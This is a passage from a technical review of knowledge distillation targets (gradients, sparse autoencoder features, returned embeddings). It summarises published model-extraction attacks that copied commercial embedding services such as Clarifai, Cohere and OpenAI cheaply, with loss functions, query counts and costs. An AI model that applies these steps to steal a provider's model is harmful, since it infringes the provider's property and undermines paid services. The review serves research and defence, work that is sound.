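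A random projection needs only one backward pass, and its result has 4,096 numbers per input token, the same as one layer's hidden states. The software can differentiate the weighted sum of the logits directly, without computing the Jacobian first. *Improved knowledge distillation by utilizing backward pass knowledge in neural networks* (Jafari, Rezagholizadeh and Ghodsi, 2023) says instead that the Jacobian has to come first, and that projections therefore still take too much computation with large vocabularies. A more serious problem is that a random weighting mostly measures tokens with almost no chance of coming next. Differentiating one relevant number, such as the log-probability of the actual next token, takes the same amount of computation and seems more useful.

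The two models' starting vectors may also differ in width. Jafari and colleagues convert one to the other with a matrix fitted to the two models' tables of starting vectors. If the models share a tokenizer, a trainer could instead calculate how each model's logit for "mat" would change if its vector for "cat" moved slightly towards its vector for "dog". This gives one number per model, whatever their widths.

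Ordinary customers can't get these gradients directly because they send tokens, not vectors. They can replace whole words, but changes that large give only a rough estimate of the gradient. Even if a service accepted vectors and returned precise logits, estimating one full gradient for a 1,000-token prompt from small changes would take about 4.1 million queries. Stolen logs are also unlikely to contain gradients, because a model doesn't need to compute them to answer users.

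### Tests on language models

Jafari and colleagues use gradients to find better training examples instead of matching gradients. They change each input in the direction that most increases the disagreement between student and teacher, then train the student on the teacher's outputs for the changed inputs. With a RoBERTa-large teacher and a six-layer student, both relatives of BERT, this raised the student's average GLUE score from 78.8 to 80.3. With only 5 to 10% of the training data, the gain was smaller, from 71.9 to 72.8, unlike in most of the image experiments. The gains may include the benefit of ordinary distillation, because the paper doesn't state whether the baseline student had a teacher.

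Wang, Li and Sun matched gradients directly in *Gradient Knowledge Distillation for Pre-trained Language Models* (2022). They report that their student models outperformed those from earlier distillation methods and behaved more consistently with the teacher. There appears to be no published test from 2025 or 2026 that matches gradients directly in a large language model.

The closest recent experiment is *Perturbing Inputs Improves Pretraining Distillation* (Cai, Dong and colleagues, 2026), which trained students with 135 million and 500 million parameters from random weights, using teachers with 1.7 billion and 1.5 billion. For the first part of training, the students learned to match the teachers' predictions on altered input vectors, made by mixing in small random amounts of other tokens or by blending two tokens into one. The students then finished training on normal text.

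The best blend lowered the loss per token by 0.025 for the small student and 0.020 for the large one. Random noise lowered it by about 0.015 and 0.012, respectively. The teacher's ordinary predictions had lowered the small student's loss by only 0.017 compared with training without a teacher. In a different set-up, hints lowered the loss of DeepMind's small student by 0.005.

By the noise identity, this might look like gradient matching at work, but two of their control experiments suggest otherwise. In one, teacher and student received independent noise, ξ and ξ′, and the gain was the same. With squared error and small noise, and leaving out the curvature terms, the average loss is then

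$$(T(x)-S(x))^2 + \sigma^2\lVert\nabla T(x)\rVert^2 + \sigma^2\lVert\nabla S(x)\rVert^2$$

This pushes the student's gradient towards zero rather than towards the teacher's. Cai and colleagues used the KL divergence, but independent noise removes the link between the two gradients with that loss too. In the other experiment, only the teacher's input was noisy, and the student still got about 90% of the gain. They tentatively suggest that noise obscures unstable details of the teacher's predictions, so the student mainly learns the more stable patterns.

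The method also worked when text was scarce. With 16 passes over 262 million tokens and a well-tuned baseline, noise lowered the small student's loss by 0.020 to 0.023, about as much as it did with fresh text under the same settings. But the method requires more teacher queries. In ordinary distillation, the teacher processes the 262 million tokens only once, whereas adding new noise on each of the first eight passes requires it to process about 2.1 billion tokens for those passes alone.

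## Sparse autoencoder features as training targets

Sparse autoencoder (SAE) features are easier to obtain than gradients because training an SAE requires the teacher's hidden states but not its weights. A student could learn to match these features, which might be cleaner targets than the raw hidden states.

### From a hidden state to features

An SAE has an encoder, which turns a hidden state h into feature values f, and a decoder, which tries to rebuild h from them:

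$$f = \text{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}h + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat h = W_{\text{dec}}f + b_{\text{dec}}$$

Because of the ReLU, each feature is either inactive or has a positive strength. Each column of W_dec is the direction that one feature stands for, and the rebuilt state ĥ is a weighted sum of those directions plus a constant. Training minimises

$$L = \lVert h - \hat h \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_k f_k$$

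The first term penalises reconstruction error. The second penalises activity, which pushes most features to zero.

Suppose the hidden state for "cat" is (3, 4), and the dictionary has entries for pets (1, 0), subjects of sentences (0, 1), and pets that are subjects (0.6, 0.8). Adding 3 of the first entry to 4 of the second gives (3, 4), with a total activity of 7. Using 5 of the third gives the same result with a total activity of 5. The penalty on total activity favours the combined feature, so the "pets" feature may stay inactive on the word "cat". Features therefore reflect the SAE's training objective as well as the teacher.

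### What features can carry

Sparse autoencoder features are attractive as training targets mainly because their meaning is fixed. If a company rotates its model's hidden states and rotates the encoder to match, the features stay the same. Someone who wants to copy coding ability could also match only the features that respond to code. Features are also compact. In the open model Pythia-410M, about 218 features are active on a typical token, so listing them takes less space than storing the 1,024 numbers of the hidden state.

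The dictionaries already exist for some open models. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) provides SAEs for every layer of Google's Gemma 3 models, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. Someone copying a closed model would have to steal a dictionary or train one on stolen hidden states.

The main objection to using features as training targets is that they are computed from the hidden state, so they can't contain any information about the input that the hidden state lacks. A student that reproduced the teacher's hidden states exactly could compute every feature with one matrix and a cut-off, but a student that reproduced only the features could recover no more than the rebuilt state ĥ.

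Features could still be easier to learn from than hidden states. The dictionary also adds some information about the teacher, though not about the input, because it summarises the teacher's hidden states from many other texts. A thief with hidden states for 10,000 tokens could not train a good dictionary on them, but might benefit from stealing a dictionary that the company had trained on hidden states for hundreds of millions of tokens.

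Classification experiments give mixed evidence on whether features are easier to use than hidden states. Gallifant, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoder Features for Classifications and Transferability*, reduced each feature to on or off and trained simple classifiers to detect toxic text and harmful prompts. These often did better than classifiers trained on hidden states, but the features came from every token in the text and the hidden states only from the last one. Martin-Linares and Ling (2026), in *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, cite a broader benchmark in which classifiers trained on raw activations often matched or beat those trained on features when labelled data was available.

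SAEs also reconstruct hidden states imperfectly, so a model predicts text less well when researchers replace its hidden states with an SAE's reconstructions. In *Low-Rank Adapting Models for Sparse Autoencoders*, Chen, Engels and Tegmark (2025) fine-tuned models to work with these reconstructions and closed 30 to 55% of the gap in prediction performance. A student model could perhaps adapt to imperfect targets in a similar way, but it would need another signal to learn the information that the SAE dropped.

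Dictionaries also vary from one training run to the next. Martin-Linares and Ling describe how a feature for punctuation can split into separate features for commas, full stops and question marks. A feature for numbers may also stop responding to dates once a dedicated date feature appears, leaving "numbers except dates", which is an odd target for a student model. The targets are consistent while a copier uses one frozen dictionary, but if the company retrains its SAE between two leaks, the feature indices in the second leak no longer correspond to those in the first.

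To find more stable features, Martin-Linares and Ling retrained a dictionary of about 65,000 features seven times, keeping a small core from each round. Only 197 features were in the core after both of the last two rounds. Stable features could be dropped, because each round kept only those with a large effect on the model's predictions. Features already in the core were more likely to stay in it, because each round started with their encoder weights.

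### SAE-FD

*SAE-FD* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses SAE features as training targets to reduce forgetting in a language model. A model fine-tuned on a series of tasks tends to get worse at the earlier ones, so SAE-FD keeps its features close to what they were after each earlier task. The teacher is an earlier version of the same model, so the method doesn't copy abilities from one model to another.

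The method first trains an SAE that turns the 4,096 outputs of the last layer's MLP into 32,768 features. After each task, it saves the MLP outputs for every token of 200 examples. While the model trains on later tasks, it processes some of these examples again, and the frozen SAE encodes both the saved and the current outputs. The method therefore stores raw activations on disk and computes the features only during training.

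The SAE is a "gated" one, which multiplies two encodings of the activation:

$$f_{\text{pre}} = \sigma\big(W_{\text{gate}}(h-b_{\text{dec}})+b_{\text{gate}}\big)\odot\big(W_{\text{enc}}(h-b_{\text{dec}})+b_{\text{enc}}\big), \qquad f = \text{ReLU}(f_{\text{pre}})$$

Here h is the MLP output, σ squeezes each number into the range from 0 to 1, and ⊙ multiplies entry by entry. While the model learns a new task, the trainer adds a weighted feature loss to the ordinary loss on that task. The feature loss is the sum of two terms:

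$$L_{\cos} = 1 - \frac{f_{\text{pre}}^{\text{now}}\cdot f_{\text{pre}}^{\text{old}}}{\lVert f_{\text{pre}}^{\text{now}}\rVert\,\lVert f_{\text{pre}}^{\text{old}}\rVert}, \qquad L_{\text{mag}} = \frac{1}{|A|}\sum_{k\in A}\big(f_{\text{pre},k}^{\text{now}}-f_{\text{pre},k}^{\text{old}}\big)^2$$

A is the set of features active in the saved version. The cosine term preserves the overall direction, and the magnitude term preserves the strength of each active feature.

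Both terms use the values before the ReLU, because the ReLU can block the training signal. Suppose a feature had a value of 2 and has fallen to −0.5. After the ReLU its value is 0, and a small change to the model leaves it at 0, so the feature's error provides no gradient for correcting it. Before the ReLU, the squared error is 6.25, and any small rise in the feature's value reduces it.

Zhang and colleagues argue that the magnitude term leaves inactive features free for new tasks. But the cosine term penalizes changes to inactive features too, because it covers all 32,768 values. For example, if three features had old values of (2, −1, −3), only the first was active. If their values are now (1, −1, −3), the cosine loss is 0.03. If a new task has also activated the second feature, giving (1, 1, −3), the magnitude loss is the same but the cosine loss rises to 0.19.

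The main test was TRACE, a series of eight tasks that includes classifying financial statements, completing code and simplifying German news. After the full series, LLaMA-2-7B-Chat had an average accuracy of 52.70% and a backward transfer of −0.46%. Backward transfer is the average change in earlier tasks' scores from the end of training on each task to the end of the series. Without protection, the figures were 34.30% and −18.50%. The average change was small partly because gains offset losses. Accuracy on science questions fell by 3.6 points, while the score on one set of arithmetic problems rose by 2.4. GORP, the strongest competing method, scored 50.40% and −0.70%, but it made only one pass through each task's data.

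Two further comparisons bear more directly on copying, because they replaced SAE features with the squared error on the raw MLP outputs:

| Model | Raw outputs: accuracy, backward transfer | SAE features: accuracy, backward transfer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Vicuna 7B | 51.31%, −0.96% | 53.50%, −0.69% |
| Mistral 7B | 56.80%, −3.33% | 57.13%, −1.47% |

Features did better in both cases, but the raw version had no cosine term, so the comparison changes the loss as well as the space. The missing term could matter a good deal, since dropping it from the SAE version on LLaMA-2 changed backward transfer from −0.46% to −0.84%. The 0.33-point gain on Mistral is also smaller than the method's apparent noise. On LLaMA-2, going from 50 to 100 saved examples lowered accuracy by 0.8 points, and going from 100 to 200 raised it by 1.05.

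Feature matching is also unusually easy in this setting, because the model and its earlier version use almost the same coordinates and one SAE works for both. Even so, on Vicuna the SAE explained over 99% of the variance on text like its training data, but 94.65% on the TRACE tasks and 90.29% by the end of fine-tuning. A separately trained student would first need a learned map into the teacher's coordinates, or a new output layer to predict the features. For a student with a 1,024-dimensional hidden state and 32,768 features to predict, that layer would have 33.6 million weights.

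### How many features fit in a narrow student

A student may also be too narrow to represent all the teacher's features. Models can represent more features than their hidden states have numbers, which researchers call superposition. It works because few features are active at once, so they seldom interfere with one another. Sarkar and Deka (2026), in *Geometric Limits of Knowledge Distillation*, use this idea to propose a minimum-width theorem for students. If each feature is inactive a fraction α of the time, a hidden state of width d can hold about d × g(α) features, where

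$$g(\alpha) = \frac{1}{(1-\alpha)\,\ln\frac{1}{1-\alpha}}$$

A student that can't hold all the teacher's features should keep the most important ones. According to the theorem, the student's minimum loss is the total importance of the features it drops, weighted by how strongly they tend to be active. If the theorem is right, no training signal can reduce a narrow student's loss below this minimum.

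For Pythia-410M, Sarkar and Deka trained an SAE on layer 12 and found 28,665 features in use, with 218.3 active on an average token. That makes 1 − α about 0.0076 and g about 26.9. A student of width 128 could hold 3,446 features and would have to drop the other 25,219. Holding all 28,665 would take a width of about 1,065, slightly more than the teacher's 1,024.

They then distilled the teacher's outputs into students of five widths, all with the same number of layers as the teacher. The predicted loss is in units of feature importance and the measured loss is a KL divergence, so only their patterns can be compared.

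| Width | Features that fit | Predicted loss | Measured loss per token |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 128 | 3,446 | 0.0795 | 1.320 |
| 256 | 6,892 | 0.0400 | 1.008 |
| 512 | 13,784 | 0.0111 | 0.733 |
| 768 | 20,676 | 0.0016 | 0.652 |
| 1,024 | 27,568 | 0.0001 | 0.586 |

The widest student's predicted loss is almost zero, but its measured loss is 0.586. Sarkar and Deka treat that 0.586 as a baseline that doesn't depend on width. It makes up 90% of the loss at width 768 and 44% at width 128. The baseline can't be architectural, as they call it, because the widest student has the teacher's width, depth and vocabulary, and a copy of the teacher's weights would bring its loss to zero.

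A more likely explanation is too little training. The students saw about 490 million tokens, while Pythia trained on about 300 billion. Another 10,000 steps lowered the narrowest student's loss by 2.8%, so the measured values are not the lowest the students could reach.

Once its slope and baseline are adjusted, the prediction fits the five measurements closely, with an R² of 0.993 (1 is a perfect fit). But five points are few, and because the wider students also have more parameters, from 18 million to 405 million, the measurements can't show whether narrower students are limited by a lack of room for features or a lack of parameters. Sarkar and Deka also fitted a curve that uses only the width and no SAE measurements. It has one more adjustable number and fits slightly better, with an R² of 0.998, but its baseline is 0.13 instead of 0.586.

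The formula fails when every feature is always active. In that case α is zero and a hidden state should hold one feature per dimension, as Sarkar and Deka state, but the formula divides by zero and gives an infinite capacity. The paper's data for layer 8 are also inconsistent, since the text gives about 7,400 active features per token and the table gives 235. Using the larger number would raise the width needed to hold them all from 1,147 to about 10,600.

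Sarkar and Deka's tests on small artificial networks, where the true features are known, are also hard to interpret. The abstract reports a median prediction accuracy above 93%, while the text gives a mean error of 93.9%. These could both be true if most predictions were close and a few were very wrong. However, they also write that the formula systematically overestimates the loss, which is a serious problem for a formula that is supposed to give the minimum loss. The correlation between predicted and actual losses was 0.93, so the formula may rank students correctly without accurately predicting the loss of any of them.

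Sarkar and Deka then used simple classifiers on the narrow students' hidden states to check what the students had lost. Even at width 128, the classifiers could recognise French, legal text, sports and three other broad properties about as well as they could from the teacher's hidden states. Sarkar and Deka suggest that compression mostly removes thousands of finer features. Some of these might matter for the specialised abilities a copier wants, but this experiment did not test that.

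### Features a student learns without seeing them

A student may learn many of the teacher's features from the outputs alone. *What Do Students Learn?* (Kang and Kim, 2026) compared image classifiers trained on CIFAR-100 with and without a teacher. The students learned from labels and the teacher's probabilities, without access to its hidden states. They shared 170 features with the teachers, while models of the same design trained without a teacher shared 96. Compared with those models, the students also used fewer features per image (about 60 versus 71, with the teachers at 59) and learned fewer rare ones.

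Feature targets therefore have less to add, at least near the output. Kang and Kim took their features from the layer just before the output, where matching the teacher's probabilities is most likely to make the hidden states similar. They also used high-variance directions instead of SAE features, and those directions would miss many of the small features that Sarkar and Deka counted.

Transcoders, close relatives of SAEs, imitate an MLP's computation using sparse features. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) describes small experiments in which students as wide as the teacher's MLP did not learn all of its neurons, which leaves some room for better targets. The paper also reports that many transcoder features are close copies of single neurons in the original MLP. Someone who already had those neurons' activations would gain little from training a transcoder to get the matching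 features.

### Tests with a separate student

No published experiment appears to have trained a separate language model to match a teacher's SAE features. The claim that features would make better targets than hidden states is therefore untested for language models, though Gemma 3 and its public dictionaries would make a test fairly easy to set up.

*Resa* (2025) describes the nearest attempt, using models of 1.5 billion parameters. The researchers trained an SAE on a source model, froze it, inserted it into a target model and fine-tuned the target around it on questions and answers without written reasoning. The abstract reports that in some cases the target kept more than 97% of the reasoning performance of a counterpart trained by reinforcement learning, at less than 1/2,000 of the training cost. This result does not compare the method with distillation. The target also learned to work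 with the source's SAE rather than to reproduce the source's features on each input.

In *Sparse-to-Sparse Feature Learning for Cross-Layer Analysis and Steering*, Kaneko, Niwa and Baldwin (2026) use sparse features as training targets, but within one model. They train small networks to predict each layer's features from those of the layer below. The language model stays frozen, so there is no student model.

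The most direct evidence comes from image classifiers. In *Knowledge Distillation By Sparse Representation Matching*, Tran, Gabbouj and Iosifidis (2021) built a dictionary for the teacher's hidden states and represented each position in an image with the few entries most similar to it. They considered exact values too strict a target, so the student instead learned which entry was strongest at each position and how active each entry was on average over the image. The student had its own dictionary and did not need to match the teacher's width. They then trained the student with ordinary logit distillation.

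On CIFAR-100, the student reached 74.73% accuracy, compared with 73.27% for logit distillation alone, 72.03% for FitNets and 75.09% for the teacher. Tran and colleagues also compared students trained on sparse targets with students trained on FitNets' hints, before any logit distillation. When they froze the student and trained only its last layer on the labels, hints did slightly better (69.95% against 69.10%), but when they trained the whole student on the labels, sparse targets did better (71.99% against 68.06%). The hidden states may therefore have carried as much useful information as the sparse targets, while the sparse targets gave the student a better starting point for further training.

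The advantage was larger when data was scarce. In the next table, a ResNet-18 student with random starting weights learned from a teacher trained on all the available images for each task. The last column shows roughly how many times more images logit distillation would need to match the sparse targets, estimated by interpolating between the logit results.

| Pictures of | Logits, 5 images per class | Hints and logits, 5 images | Sparse targets and logits, 5 images | Logits, 10 images | Equivalent increase in images |
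| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Flowers | 38.1% | 39.2% | 51.2% | 48.3% | Over 2 times |
| Birds | 25.5% | 26.5% | 34.7% | 40.6% | 1.5 times |
| Cars | 11.4% | 12.4% | 26.6% | 35.4% | 1.6 times |
| Indoor scenes | 14.6% | 13.7% | 21.2% | 23.9% | 1.6 times |
| Faces | 10.7% | 11.5% | 29.3% | 29.7% | 2.0 times |

On cars and faces, sparse targets more than doubled the accuracy, but the gain was equivalent to training on at most about twice as many images. A student with an older design, without residual connections, gained less. By the same estimate, its gain was equivalent to about 1.4 times as many images on flowers and at most 1.2 times as many on the other four sets.

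Tran and colleagues' lead over other methods almost disappeared when there was plenty of data. On ImageNet, which has about 1.3 million training images, they report an error of 28.79%, against 28.84% for a version of attention transfer. Their dictionaries were also much smaller than an SAE's, with at most 4 entries for each number in the hidden state, compared with 8 in SAE-FD and 32 in the Pythia experiments.

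## Stealing encoders through the embeddings they return

Some companies sell one kind of internal representation, called an embedding. A customer sends in a text or a picture and gets back a vector, typically from the last layer of an encoder. Customers use these vectors to search documents or train small classifiers, but they can also use them to train a copy of the encoder. Researchers have done this with paid services from Clarifai, Cohere and OpenAI.

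### How the attack works

An attacker sends the service texts or pictures, saves the embeddings it returns, and trains a student model to reproduce them. According to *Watermarks for Embeddings-as-a-Service Large Language Models* (2025), the main motives are to avoid the service's fees and to start a competing service. The basic loss is squared error or cosine distance, as in hidden-state distillation, with a learned map between the two models' embeddings if their widths differ.

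Researchers judge the student encoder by how useful its embeddings are for later tasks, since an embedding isn't right or wrong in itself. They freeze the student, train a small classifier on its embeddings for a task such as recognising traffic signs, and compare the classifier's accuracy with that of one trained on the teacher's embeddings. Some also report the student's fidelity, which is how often the two classifiers agree.

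The choice of task matters a great deal. Dziedzic, Dhawan and colleagues (2022), in *On the Difficulty of Defending Self-Supervised Learning against Model Extraction*, copied an image encoder whose developers had trained it on 1.2 million ImageNet photographs. After 200,000 queries, the copy scored 90.5% on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothes, and the teacher scored 91.9%. The copy did much worse on other tasks:

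| Task | Teacher | Copy, 50,000 queries | Copy, 200,000 queries | Copy, 250,000 queries |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothes) | 91.9% | 88.5% | 90.5% | 90.2% |
| STL10 (photographs, 10 classes) | 94.9% | 64.9% | 81.2% | 85.8% |
| CIFAR-10 (photographs, 10 classes) | 90.3% | 65.2% | 79.0% | 80.0% |
| CIFAR-100 (photographs, 100 classes) | 71.5% | 35.1% | 53.4% | 57.0% |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 79.4% | 62.1% | 48.3% | 71.5% |

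The Fashion-MNIST result makes the copy look better than it is. The copy came within four points of the teacher there after only 50,000 queries, but on CIFAR-100 it was still 14 points behind after 250,000. The swings on SVHN suggest that some of these results are also quite noisy.

### Getting more from each query

With few queries, training a student only to match the teacher's embeddings can produce a worse encoder than training one without the teacher. In *StolenEncoder*, Liu, Jia and colleagues (2022) sent 2,500 pictures to a teacher encoder trained on CIFAR-10. When tested on traffic signs, the teacher scored 80.7%, a student trained to match its embeddings scored 51.5%, and an encoder trained on the same 2,500 pictures without the teacher scored 71.4%.

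The usual remedy for a small dataset is to train on altered copies of each picture, for example by flipping it or changing its colours. Asking the teacher to embed a new copy of every picture on each of 100 passes would have raised the number of queries from 2,500 to 252,500. But this kind of encoder learns to give a picture and its altered copies similar vectors. So Liu and colleagues reused the teacher's embedding of the original picture as the target for the student's embedding of the altered one:

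$$L = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big[d\big(T(x_i),\,S(x_i)\big) + \lambda\, d\big(T(x_i),\,S(A(x_i))\big)\Big]$$

T and S are the teacher and the student, A alters a picture at random, and d is the distance between two vectors. This raised the student's accuracy to 79.2% with the original 2,500 queries. Accuracy was 79.1% with the extra 250,000 queries, so they didn't improve it.

They then copied Clarifai's paid encoder with 5,000 queries, which cost $16. The copy scored 58.2% on traffic signs, compared with 61.0% for the original. On three other tasks, it either beat the original or came within 1.5 points of it. Using the service legitimately to train and test classifiers for the four tasks cost $932, because it required embedding about 291,000 pictures.

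Another of their targets was CLIP, which OpenAI had trained on 400 million pairs of pictures and texts. They made their copy with 113,000 pictures, and it kept at least 93% of CLIP's accuracy on each task. But the tasks only involved recognising digits, clothes, house numbers and traffic signs. None tested whether the copy could match pictures with text, which is what CLIP learned to do.

### Why comparing pictures helps

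The other main improvement is a contrastive loss, which compares each of the student's vectors with those of other pictures as well as with its own target. Sha, He and colleagues (2022), in *Can't Steal?*, use this version in an attack called Cont-Steal:

$$L_i = -\ln\frac{e^{\,\text{sim}(s_i,t_i)/\tau}}{\sum_k e^{\,\text{sim}(s_i,t_k)/\tau} + \sum_{k\ne i} e^{\,\text{sim}(s_i,s_k)/\tau}}$$

Here s and t are the student's and teacher's vectors, sim is cosine similarity, and τ is a temperature. The loss is small when the student's vector for a picture is much closer to the teacher's vector for that picture than to any other vector.

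Suppose the student's vector for a cat has a similarity of 0.9 to the teacher's cat vector and 0.8 to the teacher's dog vector. With τ = 0.1, and leaving out the second sum, the loss is 0.31. If the similarity to the dog vector falls to 0.5, the loss drops to 0.02. Plain matching would give both cases the same loss, because the cosine distance to the correct target is 0.1 in each. The difference matters because classifiers and search engines depend on telling cats from dogs.

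In one test, Sha and colleagues copied an encoder trained on CIFAR-10 by sending it pictures from STL10. Cont-Steal's agreement with the teacher was 0.841, compared with 0.479 for plain matching. But Cont-Steal also uses altered pictures, so the contrastive loss may not deserve all the credit. Their comparison of several attacks on a similar encoder helps to separate the two:

| Attack | Altered pictures | Contrastive loss | Agreement, querying with CIFAR-10 | Agreement, querying with STL10 |
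| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Plain matching | No | No | 0.785 | 0.499 |
| StolenEncoder | Yes | No | 0.811 | 0.766 |
| Dziedzic and colleagues' contrastive attack | No | Yes | 0.826 | 0.806 |
| Cont-Steal | Yes | Yes | 0.845 | 0.829 |

Either change closes most of the gap, and using both adds only a little. Plain matching also does fairly well when the attacker queries with images like those in the teacher's training data.

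Squared error can give a more accurate copy than the contrastive loss when there are few queries. When Dziedzic and colleagues queried a CIFAR-10 encoder with pictures of house numbers, squared error did better after 1,000 queries (43.4% against 38.6%), but the contrastive loss did better after 50,000 (71.8% against 61.6%). A later method, *Refine, Discriminate and Align* (2023), combines the two ideas. It matches the length and direction of the teacher's vectors while pushing the vectors of different pictures apart.

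Sha and colleagues estimate that copying an encoder cost them about $12, including $10 for 10,000 queries, compared with $59 to train the original. However, their published algorithm sends the original encoder a newly altered version of every picture on each pass. At the same price per query, 100 passes over 10,000 pictures would cost $1,000, unless the attacker saved and reused the first set of embeddings.

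### Labels, probabilities and embeddings

Attackers can also copy a service that returns only answers. In *Thieves on Sesame Street!*, Krishna, Tomar and colleagues (2019) copied BERT models adapted to particular tasks. They sent the models text from Wikipedia and trained a publicly available BERT model on the replies. *From Models to Services* (2026) lists this among the earliest thefts of language models. Copying a sentiment classifier cost about $62, and the copy scored 91.4%, against the original's 93.1%. A copy trained on replies to random strings of words still scored 90.1%. Copying a model for MNLI, which tests whether one sentence follows from another, cost about $388, and the copy scored 77.8%, against the original's 85.8%.

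Returning probabilities instead of only the top label improved the copies by 0.1 to 0.8 percentage points. The benefit was much larger in Hinton and colleagues' speech experiment, but the tasks here had only two or three possible answers, so the probabilities carried little extra information.

Much of the copy's performance came from the attackers' own starting model. On a reading-comprehension test, a copy that started from BERT scored 86.1, but a small model without that pretraining scored 58.9. The small model scored 79.5 when trained on the teacher's answers to real questions, so it had the capacity to do better. Krishna and colleagues' attackers therefore started with most of the language ability they needed, and their copies had to learn only the task.

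Dziedzic and colleagues isolated what embeddings add by training two students from the same teacher, an encoder trained on CIFAR-10, and varying only what it returned. One student learned from the encoder's embeddings, and the other from the labels of a CIFAR-10 classifier built on that encoder. To make the comparison fair, the team then trained a new last layer for each student on correctly labelled examples.

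| Test | Teacher | Copy from embeddings | Copy from labels |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10 | 79.0% | 75.5% | 66.9% |
| STL10 | 67.9% | 64.6% | 56.0% |
| SVHN | 65.1% | 69.6% | 38.1% |

Embeddings added 8.6 points on CIFAR-10 and 31.5 on SVHN. This makes sense because labels such as "frog" and "truck" teach a student little about the shapes of digits, while an embedding of 512 numbers also describes features that the classifier does not use. Without the new last layer, the student trained on labels scored 65.6% on CIFAR-10, so the extra training made little difference on that dataset.

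Sha and colleagues found a similar pattern. When the attacker queried with CIFAR-10 pictures, agreement was 0.712 for students trained on labels and 0.785 for those trained on embeddings. With pictures of house numbers, it was 0.192 and 0.507. They also tested training on probabilities, which gave 35.9% accuracy with STL10 pictures, compared with 50.0% for embeddings. But only the students trained on embeddings got a last layer trained on correct labels, so these differences overstate what the embeddings contributed.

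*Model Stealing Attacks Against Inductive Graph Neural Networks* (2021) treats the students more equally by giving each one a classifier trained on correct labels. Its target models classify items in networks, such as papers linked by citations, and return an embedding, class probabilities or a position on a two-dimensional map. The attack reportedly succeeds even with the map, which provides only two numbers per item. A student may not need much from the teacher when there are only three to eight classes and it has correct labels to learn from.

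These gains are hard to convert into a number of queries saved. In Krishna and colleagues' experiments, increasing the queries tenfold, from 39,000 to 393,000, raised the MNLI copy's accuracy by 9.8 points, and another tenfold increase added only 1.5. If image encoders behaved the same way, the 8.6-point gain on CIFAR-10 would equal the effect of somewhat less than a tenfold increase in queries where accuracy is still rising quickly, and of more than a tenfold increase where it is rising slowly. This is a rough guess, since the models and tasks are very different.

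### Commercial text encoders

In *Sentence Embedding Encoders are Easy to Steal but Hard to Defend* (2023), Dziedzic and other researchers extended the attack to text encoders that embed sentences. They report needing as few as one query for every 40 examples in the teacher's training data. But Tamber, Xian and Lin point out in *Can't Hide Behind the API* (2024) that the attackers knew the teacher's architecture and training data.

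Tamber and colleagues had neither when they copied OpenAI's and Cohere's leading embedding models. They collected embeddings for about 9.2 million search queries and web passages, held back 500,000 to choose the best version of each student model, and trained on the rest. The embeddings cost about $88 from OpenAI and $68 from Cohere. Training a BERT student with 340 million parameters cost another $198, so copying each model cost less than $300 in total.

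They scored the models on how well they ranked search results, from 0 to 100:

| Test | Cohere | Copy of Cohere | OpenAI | Copy of OpenAI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Searches like the training data | 71.1 | 71.8 | 71.7 | 68.8 |
| Average of 17 other search tests | 52.8 | 47.1 | 52.5 | 46.7 |

The copies were about as good as the originals on familiar material but lost five or six points elsewhere. Most of the Cohere copy's loss came from embedding documents. When it embedded only the queries and Cohere's model embedded the documents, it scored 51.9. An attacker could therefore pay to embed a collection once and then search it without further fees. This works only if the copy reproduces the original's coordinates, since otherwise its query embeddings would be in the wrong places relative to the documents.

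Cosine distance did better than Sha and colleagues' contrastive loss in these experiments, averaging 52.1, while the contrastive loss averaged 47.1 with the better of two temperatures. Tamber and colleagues suggest that the contrastive loss may do harm when the training texts are similar, because it pushes their vectors apart. They didn't tune the temperature carefully, so the result is not strong evidence against the contrastive loss. Cosine distance had done badly in *StolenEncoder*, where the vectors' lengths carried information, but OpenAI and Cohere return vectors of length one.

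Cohere's model was much easier to copy. With 100,000 training texts, a smaller BERT student scored 67.5 on the familiar searches. The copy of OpenAI's model scored 59.4 with the same number of texts and 64.9 with 400,000. At the prices above, the 100,000 Cohere embeddings would cost less than a dollar and the training about $4.50, not counting the texts used to choose the best version. Tamber and colleagues suspect that Cohere's model also started from BERT, because it uses BERT's tokenizer. If so, this is another case where sharing a starting point helps the student. OpenAI's vectors also have three times as many dimensions as Cohere's, which may have made them harder to reproduce.

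An attacker might not need to pay Cohere for embeddings, because the company has published its embeddings of the same collection of web passages, which many researchers use.

These appear to be the most recent published costs of stealing a commercial embedding model. Newer papers mostly assume the attack works and study how to detect it, or they study other risks. For example, *Geometry-Aware Localized Watermarking for Copyright Protection in Embedding-as-a-Service* (2026) studies detection, while *How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?* (2026) tries to recover private text from its embedding. The attacker in the second paper can still collect as many pairs of text and embedding as the budget allows, and copying the encoder requires only those pairs.

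### Finding a hidden encoder

Many services build a classifier on someone else's encoder and return only the classifier's labels. *Pre-trained Encoder Inference* (Fu, Sun and colleagues, 2024) shows how to identify the encoder. For each candidate encoder, the attacker starts with random noise and adjusts it until the candidate gives it nearly the same embedding as a chosen photograph. Other encoders still give the two images different embeddings. If the service gives such pairs the same label unusually often, it probably uses that candidate.

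The attacker can then get embeddings directly from the encoder's supplier. Fu and colleagues report that this improved later attempts to copy image classifiers by a factor of 2 to 20. Accuracy can increase twentyfold only if the first copy scored 5% or less, so the attacks that improved most had almost completely failed before.

They estimate the cost at no more than $100 per candidate. Their settings require about a million queries to each candidate, so the estimate assumes a price of at most ten cents per thousand queries. At the $3.20 per thousand that Clarifai charged in 2022, each candidate would cost about $3,200.

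*Embedding Inference Attack* (2026) considers a related setting, in which the encoder helps an application find documents and the attacker sees only the application's outputs.

### Why a chat model is different

An encoder's product is its embeddings, so a student model that returns the same vectors has copied its capability and can replace the service. The user supplies whatever uses the embeddings, such as a search index or a classifier.

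A middle layer of a chat model does only part of the work of predicting the next token. As Han's damaged models showed, a student can match hidden states and still make useless predictions. Even if a company built its embedding model from its chat model, copying the embeddings would not be enough to reproduce the chat model's abilities. The student might learn to place two questions about the same programming error close together without learning how to fix the error.

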